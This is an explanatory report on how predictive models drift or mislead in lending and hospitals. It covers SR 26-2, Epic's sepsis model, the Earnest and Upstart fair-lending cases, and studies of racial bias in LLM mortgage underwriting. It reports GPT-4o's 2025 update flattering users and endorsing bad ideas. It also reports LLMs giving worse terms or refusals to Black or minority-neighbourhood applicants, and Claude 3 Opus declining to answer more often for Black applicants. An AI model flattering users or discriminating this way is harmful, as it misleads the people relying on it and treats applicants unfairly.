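The bank regulators' guidance that mentions out-of-time testing, SR 26-2, dates from 17 April 2026. It comes from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It replaced the 2011 general guidance on models (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering (SR 21-8).

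The guidance advises banks to check whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or market conditions change. If it doesn't, the bank may need to adjust the model, rebuild it, or add an overlay (a correction to the model's output). The guidance doesn't prescribe a test or a schedule. How often a bank checks a model should depend on how important the model is and how soon new data arrive.

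The same advice applies to models that banks buy. A vendor may withhold its code or data, but the bank should still understand how the model works and compare its predictions with real outcomes. For a bank that uses Upstart's models, this means tracking defaults on its own loans instead of relying on Upstart's index.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Because it isn't enforceable, regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

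The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance's advice is still sound. As Wang notes, it warned that a change in the lender's strategy can change a scoring model's results, and that banks should rule this out before blaming the model.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them under their own policies. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including these systems.

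The exclusion matters because a vendor can change a generative model while a bank is using it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company later said that its automated tests and trials with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Suppose a bank's staff had used ChatGPT that week to look for weaknesses in business loan applications. The assessments might have become too favourable even though the applications and the staff's instructions were the same as before, so PSI and every other check on the inputs would have shown no change. A bank can reduce this risk by using a dated version that the vendor doesn't alter, where one is available, and by regularly running a fixed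 set of cases and comparing the answers with earlier ones. SR 26-2 recommends continued monitoring of vendors' models, but the exclusion means this recommendation doesn't apply to a model like GPT-4o.

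## A hospital warning system that the pandemic threw off: the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals, like banks, often buy predictive models from vendors. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, supplies one that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals have used it.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three people who die in a US hospital has it. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival, but the first signs, such as a fever, have many other causes. Hospitals used to rely on simple rules that raised constant false alarms. A doctor at Saint Louis University Hospital told Amy Carpenter Aquino of the magazine CAP Today that "pretty much everybody" who came in triggered the hospital's old system.

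Epic developed its model with data from 405,000 patient visits at three health systems. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model uses 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders and existing illnesses. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it gives each patient a new risk score between 0 and 100. If the score reaches a threshold, an alert appears in the software that doctors and nurses already have open. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

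### Sicker patients and a new cause of fever

In April 2020, three to four weeks after Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, the committee that oversees its clinical AI decided to turn off the alerts because nurses had reported too many of them. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explain that the pandemic had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. This was concept drift, because a fever that would once have suggested a bacterial infection now often came from the coronavirus.

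The mix of patients changed too. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at four health systems, including Michigan's. It used a threshold of 6 at all four and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
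| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of their healthier patients, but that can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the 3,500 missing patients would have triggered an alert, alerts would have stayed at 953 a day and the share of patients with alerts would have risen only to 14%. By the third week there were about 410 more alerts a day, so the remaining patients must also have had higher scores than earlier patients.

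The study did not measure how many of the alerts were wrong. Some of the extra alerts were probably right, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found sepsis caused by COVID-19 in 28.2% of coronavirus-positive admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics don't work against a virus.

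The model may also have ranked patients about as well as before. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which the model distinguished septic patients from others about as well among patients with COVID-19 as among those without it. If COVID-19 simply raised everyone's score, AUC would not have revealed the problem the nurses noticed. A weekly count of alerts would have revealed it, perhaps a week or two before Michigan acted.

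### Poor results before the pandemic

The model had other problems at Michigan besides the pandemic. In June 2021, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published a test of the model by Andrew Wong, who also led the 24-hospital study, and his colleagues. The test covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

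Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. About 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, and with the threshold at 6, the model missed two-thirds of these cases. It flagged 18% of patients, but only 12% of those flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case.

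Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before launch (quoted in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more cases. The threshold doesn't affect the AUC, so it can't explain why the AUC was low. Tuning the model to local patients might have raised the AUC.

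Epic also said that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers cited the same share, about 7% of the patients with sepsis, as evidence of how little the model added.

The data end before the pandemic began, so drift during it cannot explain these results. The more likely cause is a failure to transfer, meaning a model works less well in a new place than where its developers built it. Epic had trained the model at three other health systems. Its performance also varied between places in a later study of nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

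Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from what each side counted as sepsis. Epic used a proxy label, identifying cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dating the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition closer to the federal government's. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the company had answered a less useful question. To measure separately how much accuracy the model lost by moving to a new hospital, someone would have to apply Michigan's definition at the three original health systems.

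The distinction matters because a hospital can find a transfer failure before launch. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a new model silently at first, so the hospital can check it before staff see its output. A silent trial in 2019 could have revealed the low AUC, but not what would happen in April 2020.

### Scores that rose after the doctor acted

The model's inputs included medication orders, which depend on what doctors already suspect. Suppose a doctor thinks at 10:00 that a patient has sepsis and orders antibiotics. At 10:20 the patient's score rises from 4 to 9, and at 11:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A standard evaluation counts this as a correct prediction made 40 minutes early, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

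Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. Kamran and colleagues measured its effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the septic cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Kamran's team took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

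| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that and before any relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell furthest when the researchers excluded scores that came after an order for a blood culture. Doctors often order this test for bacteria in the blood when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's data unintentionally encode doctors' suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

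Leakage explains only part of the decline, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information about the patient. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15 over the same interval. As a rough estimate, more than half of the Epic model's decline would have happened without leakage.

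Epic responded that other organisations had used the model in different ways and published evidence that it helped patients (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*). The best such evidence comes from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, which randomly assigned emergency patients to ordinary care or to care with the model's warning displayed. According to Epic's account in Siwicki, patients with sepsis in the warning group got antibiotics almost an hour faster. The trial tested the warning together with a team of doctors and pharmacists who acted on it, so a hospital that installs only the software may not get the same benefit. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

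### When treatment makes a correct alert appear wrong

When a model's alerts help patients, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. The hospital records an outcome for every patient, but the alerts may have changed some of those outcomes. This problem is harder to notice than the one in lending, where a lender knows that it has no repayment outcome for the people it declined.

In a hypothetical example, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 would go into shock, along with 20 of the other 900. Doctors treat everyone who is flagged and prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

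| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Alerts that appear correct | 40% | 10% |
| Shock cases that the model flagged | 67% | 33% |

The model predicts as well as it did before, but its measured accuracy has fallen sharply because its warnings saved 30 people from shock. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a "victim of its own success".

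Retraining the model on the new records makes the problem worse. In those records, patients with these warning signs have only a 10% risk of shock, so the retrained model gives them lower scores and may stop flagging them. If doctors then stop treating them early, the cases of shock return. At Larkfield, by contrast, the feedback loop made the model's mistakes look correct.

Alerts can also make a sepsis model appear more accurate than it is. Many definitions of sepsis require that a doctor has ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, a patient with organ trouble from another cause may be recorded as a sepsis case that the model predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* explains that even steady accuracy does not prove a model is safe. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to die, more of those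 patients die and the predictions appear correct.

Vaid and colleagues simulated the effect of acting on predictions in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023). Using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, they varied how often doctors acted on a prediction and how well the treatment worked. They set each model to catch 90% of true cases and measured its specificity, the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom it did not flag.

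- A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining on records from its own period of use.
- A new model for deaths lost 8% to 15% if the hospital had already been using a model for acute kidney injury. Doctors' responses to the first model had changed the records that the second one learned from.
- When the hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

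The ranges are wide because the results depend on how doctors respond, which hospitals rarely know in advance. No method of updating the models worked in every case. The researchers recommend recording when a prediction influences a decision, and simulating an updating strategy at each hospital before using it, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

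Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, compare ways to measure accuracy despite this problem. A hospital could withhold alerts from a random group of patients so that the model couldn't affect their outcomes, but those patients might come to harm. It could track death rates instead, but these also change with the season and with other improvements in care. The researchers' own method estimates how many cases the treatment prevented and adds them back. In simulations, it recovered the model's true accuracy. It requires knowing every important reason why some patients got treatment and others didn't, and so far it works only for models that make one prediction per patient, while a sepsis model makes dozens.

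### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of formula, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each adjusted it locally. The old version, which kept running in the background for comparison, had an AUC that ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. The table shows the new version's results with the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

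| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A threshold that works at one hospital still may not work at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures also exclude patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was ready, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

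Leakage seems to be a smaller problem in the new version than in the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The alerts could have influenced what doctors ordered, and therefore which cases were recorded as sepsis, but the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version launched.

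Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided that risk by testing the new version, without local adjustment, while it ran silently at three Boston-area hospitals. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. But staff receive alerts throughout a patient's stay, so the researchers also tested, for each hour of the stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. By that measure, the AUC averaged 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

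Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the load on staff. In the Boston data, an eight-hour mute reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later, correct one. Wong and colleagues still recommend muting, because without it their four health systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred in the following 12 hours.

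Neither study measured whether patients did better. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* looked at 14,254 hospital stays after one health system turned on Epic's alerts, and compared the death rate with predictions based on earlier stays. The rate among all inpatients was 1.21%, a third lower than the expected 1.82%. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths, so the alerts alone would have had to prevent nearly all sepsis-related deaths to produce that drop. Something else had probably changed too, such as the season or the mix of patients, and the models used to predict the expected rate are also subject to drift.

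### What hospitals check after launch

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that each hospital give a committee the authority to switch off a model and give staff an easy way to report problems. Their checklist covers changes that could affect a model's inputs, such as new laboratory tests, software updates and billing rules. Hospitals seem to do much less than this in practice. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and hospitals rarely set aside money to do it.

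*SMART*, a proposed standard for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample monitoring plan. Every three months, the hospital checks the model's calibration and its AUC for different groups of patients. It validates the model again if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the rate of the predicted condition changes by more than 10%. A quarterly check would have been too slow in spring 2020, when the share of patients with alerts more than doubled in three weeks. The AUC limit could also flag a useful model, because a model's AUC can fall when its alerts lead to effective treatment. Before replacing a flagged model, the hospital would need to know which patients doctors had treated because of an alert.

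## Earnest: a student lender accused of building past discretion into its models

Massachusetts accused the student lender Earnest Operations of designing a lending model to repeat its staff's earlier decisions. Epic's sepsis model also learned from human judgment, because the tests and drugs doctors ordered reflected their suspicions, but probably nobody intended that. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and to change how it builds and tests its models. It denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

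Earnest makes and refinances student loans, and until 2020 it also made personal loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office set out its allegations against the company in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that the state filed in court instead of suing. Several of the allegations concern disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not the harm was intended.

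### From underwriters' decisions to a model

Earnest's models gave each applicant a score and recommended whether to make the loan and at what interest rate. Under its written policy, only a senior credit officer or a credit committee could approve an exception, but the state alleges that individual underwriters overrode the models until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors but no rules for weighing them, and no set way of recording why they had departed from a recommendation. For example, someone with a job at a top law firm could get a discount because underwriters expected that person's income to rise. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

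Discretion doesn't always favour the same people, but a discount for prestigious jobs passes on whatever advantages helped people get those jobs. Without written reasons for a decision, nobody can later tell whether it came from good judgment or prejudice.

Until 13 September 2017, the refinancing model also used the cohort default rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 borrowers from one college default, compared with 30 from another. The model gives a lower score to everyone from the first college, including the 880 who repay. If that college's students come from poorer families, a new graduate pays more because of earlier students' disadvantages. The state alleges that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

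Until June 2023, Earnest also refused anyone who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident with a green card. It applied this rule before people could submit a full application, so it did not consider their ability to repay. Because it refused them, Earnest collected no repayment records that might have shown the rule was unnecessary.

The most unusual allegation concerns the model for new student loans, which Earnest began offering in 2019. The state says Earnest designed the model, at least in part, to replicate decisions on refinancing applications. A lender might copy old decisions because a new product has no repayment history. But those decisions are a proxy label, because they record what the lender did, not who would have repaid.

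Suppose Larkfield's loan officers approved 80% of applicants from one college and 60% of equally qualified applicants from another. A model trained to predict their decisions is most accurate if it reproduces that gap. Even if graduates of both colleges repay equally often, the model cannot learn this, because it does not predict repayment. At Earnest, if the decisions used for training included some from before September 2017, the college default rate could have kept affecting results after its removal from the refinancing model.

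Applicants had little chance of noticing. Lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, and Earnest's employees chose them from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out some of the educational inputs the models used, so employees picked another reason. When Earnest later automated the reasons, the software sometimes produced none, and an employee had to guess the reason for the refusal.

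The assurance gives no approval rates by race and no estimate of how many people lost money, so outsiders can't judge the size of the harm. It alleges that the college default rate produced an actual disparity, but only that the green card rule "created a risk" of one.

### What Earnest has to test and record

The state alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. The company had a policy that someone must certify each new lending criterion as compliant, but its compliance officer never received a certificate. Under the settlement, Earnest must:

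- test its lending models and automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee;
- keep an inventory of its models, with the algorithm, data, parameters, dates of use and test results for each;
- record every application's inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used that prediction, the decision, the price and any later missed payments;
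- document every underwriting decision, including those that rely on human judgment, and keep the records for four years;
- make sure that the reasons in refusal notices are specific and accurate.

Earnest may no longer use college default rates or school rankings in any model. It must also drop the green card rule and make sure no new model reproduces it. The company must report regularly on its compliance, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement doesn't require any of the $2.5 million to go to borrowers, though the attorney general may use it for them.

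The record of how Earnest used each prediction would do more than the others to prevent a repeat. Developers could use it to find the cases in which a person overruled the model and leave them out of the next model's training data. Earnest could also have run a simple test of the college default rate's effect in 2017 by scoring the same applicants with and without it, then comparing approval rates by race.

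### What an adverse impact ratio of 0.70 means

The usual way to compare approval rates is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Suppose Larkfield approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 420 of 1,000 in another:

(420 / 1,000) / (600 / 1,000) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

This is below the customary threshold of 0.80, which US regulators developed as a rule of thumb for hiring. Larkfield would have to approve 60 more people in the second group to reach it.

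The ratio doesn't show whether Larkfield treats equally qualified people differently or whether applicants in one group have lower incomes and more debt. In US mortgage lending, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo's *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that observable risk factors explained most of the racial differences in refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and the researchers attributed at least some of it to risk factors they could not observe directly. Deliberate discrimination by lenders is therefore less likely to have caused most of the differences, but the risk factors themselves, such as credit scores, may still reflect past discrimination.

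The result also depends on whether one compares approvals or refusals. In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for the most common type of home-purchase loan and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. If we count every applicant who wasn't refused as approved, the adverse impact ratio is 83.4 / 94.2, or 0.89, which passes the 0.80 threshold even though Black applicants were almost three times as likely to be refused.

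Small numbers make the ratio unreliable. If Larkfield approves six of ten people in one group and four of ten in another, the ratio is 0.67, but one more approval in the second group raises it to 0.83. The ratio also leaves out the price of the loan and anyone who never applied. A lender whose advertising reached only the safest borrowers in each group could have a ratio near 1 even though many other people never heard of its loans.

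### Estimating race when nobody has recorded it

US mortgage lenders have to ask applicants about their race and report the answers. For most other consumer loans, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask, so anyone who wants to test a model has to estimate race. The CFPB has used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their address:

P(race given surname and place) is proportional to P(race given surname) × P(place given race)

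Suppose 40% of people with Ruth's surname are Black and the other 60% are white. Her neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and one in 40,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.4 / 10,000 = 0.00004 for Black and 0.6 / 40,000 = 0.000015 for white. The estimated chance that Ruth is Black is the first result divided by the sum of both, 0.00004 / 0.000055, or about 73%.

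Such estimates are too uncertain to support any conclusion about Ruth, but testers can add them up over thousands of applicants. Errors can still hide a gap. In the example with a ratio of 0.70, suppose the method assigns a random fifth of each group to the other group. The measured approval rates become 56.4% and 45.6%, and the ratio rises to 0.81, just above the threshold. Real errors are not random, so they can also exaggerate a gap. The method most easily identifies Black applicants who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If lenders approve them less often than other Black applicants, the measured gap will be too large.

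Lenders may not use race as an input, but a model can recover much of the same information from proxies, which are inputs that correlate with race, such as an applicant's college or neighbourhood. Removing the obvious proxies doesn't always help, because a complex model can combine several harmless-looking inputs into a new one. Many proxies also carry real information about risk. Income, for example, differs between racial groups, but no lender could sensibly ignore it.

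Lawyers therefore use a narrower term, "close proxy", for an input that improves a model's predictions solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic. Using one counts as disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, much as if the lender had used race itself. A model without close proxies can still have a disparate impact.

### The search for a fairer model at Upstart

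Upstart, the lender whose models had trouble with the changing economy, also uses information about applicants' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but later agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

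Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats them as earning 10% more than the average for other colleges. This removed the average income gap between the two types of college while letting Upstart keep some information about colleges, whereas Earnest had to stop using its college variables entirely.

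The last report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), restates the main findings. The monitor found no quantitative evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, though its method could not check combinations of inputs. But it found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants less often, with an adverse impact ratio below 0.90, a threshold the monitor had chosen as a stricter version of 0.80. It considered such gaps common in credit models and not proof of a violation. According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the gap an industry-wide challenge resulting from decades of racial inequities.

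Because of the gap, the monitor looked for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same business purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. It used software to try many combinations of Upstart's inputs and settings, retraining the model each time and measuring its accuracy and approval gap. An alternative could not create a significant new gap for another group, such as women or older people. It also could not be "meaningfully worse" at predicting how much money each loan would bring in, but the two sides never agreed on what that meant.

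The monitor explained its standard in the third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022). Developers often divide their data into five parts, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The error differs from part to part, so the model's average error is uncertain. The monitor wanted Upstart to accept an alternative model whose average error was within one standard error of the current model's average, a range that covers about 68% of the expected variation. For Upstart's model, one standard error was 10 points on the company's confidential error scale.

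Upstart compared the two models part by part instead. Invented figures show how the two methods can disagree:

| Part of the data | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 506 | 6 |
| 4 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 5 | 530 | 535 | 5 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The current model's average has a standard error of 10, so the monitor would accept anything up to 510, including the alternative's 505. But Upstart would reject the alternative because it does worse on every part by almost the same amount, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

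Upstart's method is better at showing whether an alternative is less accurate, while the monitor wanted to know whether the loss matters in practice. In an experiment with a simplified model, an alternative was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the same period as the training data. On loans from the following quarter, it was 0.4 points worse overall and did better on two of five parts. If a small advantage in development largely disappears within months, a lender gives up little by choosing the fairer model. However, the monitor had used later loans to decide which inputs to remove, and it is unclear whether, or in which direction, this affected the results.

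The width of the monitor's range depends on how many tests the developers run, which has nothing to do with how much inaccuracy a business can tolerate. With 15 tests instead of five, the range would shrink from about 10 points to 5. Estimating the financial effect directly would be more convincing, but the monitor tried this and got mixed results. Upstart would probably have earned more directly from an alternative, but its banks and investors might have been affected in ways that later hurt the company.

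Upstart, which depends on banks and investors who pay close attention to how well it predicts loan losses, maintained that the monitor's standard would "unacceptably compromise" its models' accuracy. The monitor replied that lenders will rarely if ever adopt an alternative if it has to match the current model's accuracy exactly, because developers have already tuned the current model to be as accurate as possible. Some other lenders accept a fixed loss of accuracy, for example up to 5% on a standard measure. The monitor argued that a lender would find it hard to reject a fairer model for a loss of accuracy that it tolerates elsewhere.

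The monitor found an alternative model that would probably have met its standard and reduced the gap for Black applicants. Upstart had replaced the original model by the time the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor instead recommended that Upstart use the monitor's search method for future updates. Upstart adopted most of the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but not the one on accuracy. It also developed its own search technique, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and helps reduce them. Because of the cost, Upstart planned to use this technique mainly when the ratio was below 0.80. It expected substantial improvements, but the monitor did not verify them.

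### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Upstart's and Earnest's models score a fixed set of inputs, but a large language model can read a whole application. It has also learned about borrowers from general text, some of it prejudiced. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested how such models judge mortgage applications that are identical except for the applicant's race.

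The researchers took 1,000 real US applications from 2022. They made six versions of each by describing the applicant as Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of the 6,000 applications and what interest rate to charge. In further experiments they replaced the stated race with a name that most people associate with one race, or with a city that had a high or low share of Black residents. The table shows how much worse GPT-4 Turbo treated applicants who were described as Black, or whose name or city suggested they were.

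| Signal in the application | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City | 0.3 points (could be chance) | 0.06 points |
| Stated race, with an instruction to "use no bias" | none detected | 0.14 points |

Stated race affected approval as much as lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would. Applicants with weak credit fared worst. A Black applicant with a score of 654 and an average-sized loan would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years because of the higher rate.

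Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that lenders are unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race. The effects of names and cities were much smaller, but they are more relevant to real use because a chatbot or an assistant for loan officers would routinely have that information. A name or city may also suggest differences other than race, such as local economic conditions, though the applications were otherwise the same.

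The team repeated the main test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval results varied. One of Meta's models approved everybody, so it had no approval gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer when the applicant was Black, giving a usable response 74% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for white applicants. When it answered, its approval gap was 9.8 points.

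Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed its approval gap and 60% of its interest rate gap. Telling it to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. The shorter instruction's success suggests that the model could judge the applications without using race but didn't do so by default.

Bowen and colleagues also looked at 1,000 real loans to see whether higher rates for Black borrowers could reflect a higher risk of default. They found no significant difference in missed payments, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial difference in either direction. In the team's January 2026 slides, Black borrowers were 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Fewer than 10% of all borrowers fell behind.

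All eight models date from April 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four somewhat newer but small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 8,373 applications that real lenders had refused and gave each model two versions of each. One version used the applicant's actual neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the other substituted a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. The prompt included the minority share of the neighbourhood's population but not the applicant's race.

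Three of the four models refused the first version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of the same applications in white neighbourhoods. The researchers then tried several instructions against bias. This table shows the average refusal gap in percentage points for two of them:

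| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 0.6 | near zero | 1.8 |

An instruction that reduced the gap in one model could increase it in another, so "use no bias" worked with GPT-4 Turbo but doesn't work with every model. The results may exaggerate the problem. The applications lacked credit scores, which could have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a prompt format that the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions.

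Mistral looked nearly fair on approval rates, but its reasons for refusal differed by neighbourhood. When it refused both the Hispanic-neighbourhood and white-neighbourhood versions of a New York application, it included the vague reason "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood ones. Llama Open Finance cited credit history more often when refusing applicants from minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no information about it. An applicant who gets a wrong or empty reason, as with Earnest's drop-down menu, doesn't know what to correct or challenge.

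Neither study shows how the leading models of late 2026 would behave. A lender considering one of them can run the same kind of test with its own prompts and application forms.

### US law since July 2026

The monitor's search for a fairer model followed a three-step legal test. Someone first has to show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the practice may be illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would also meet that need.

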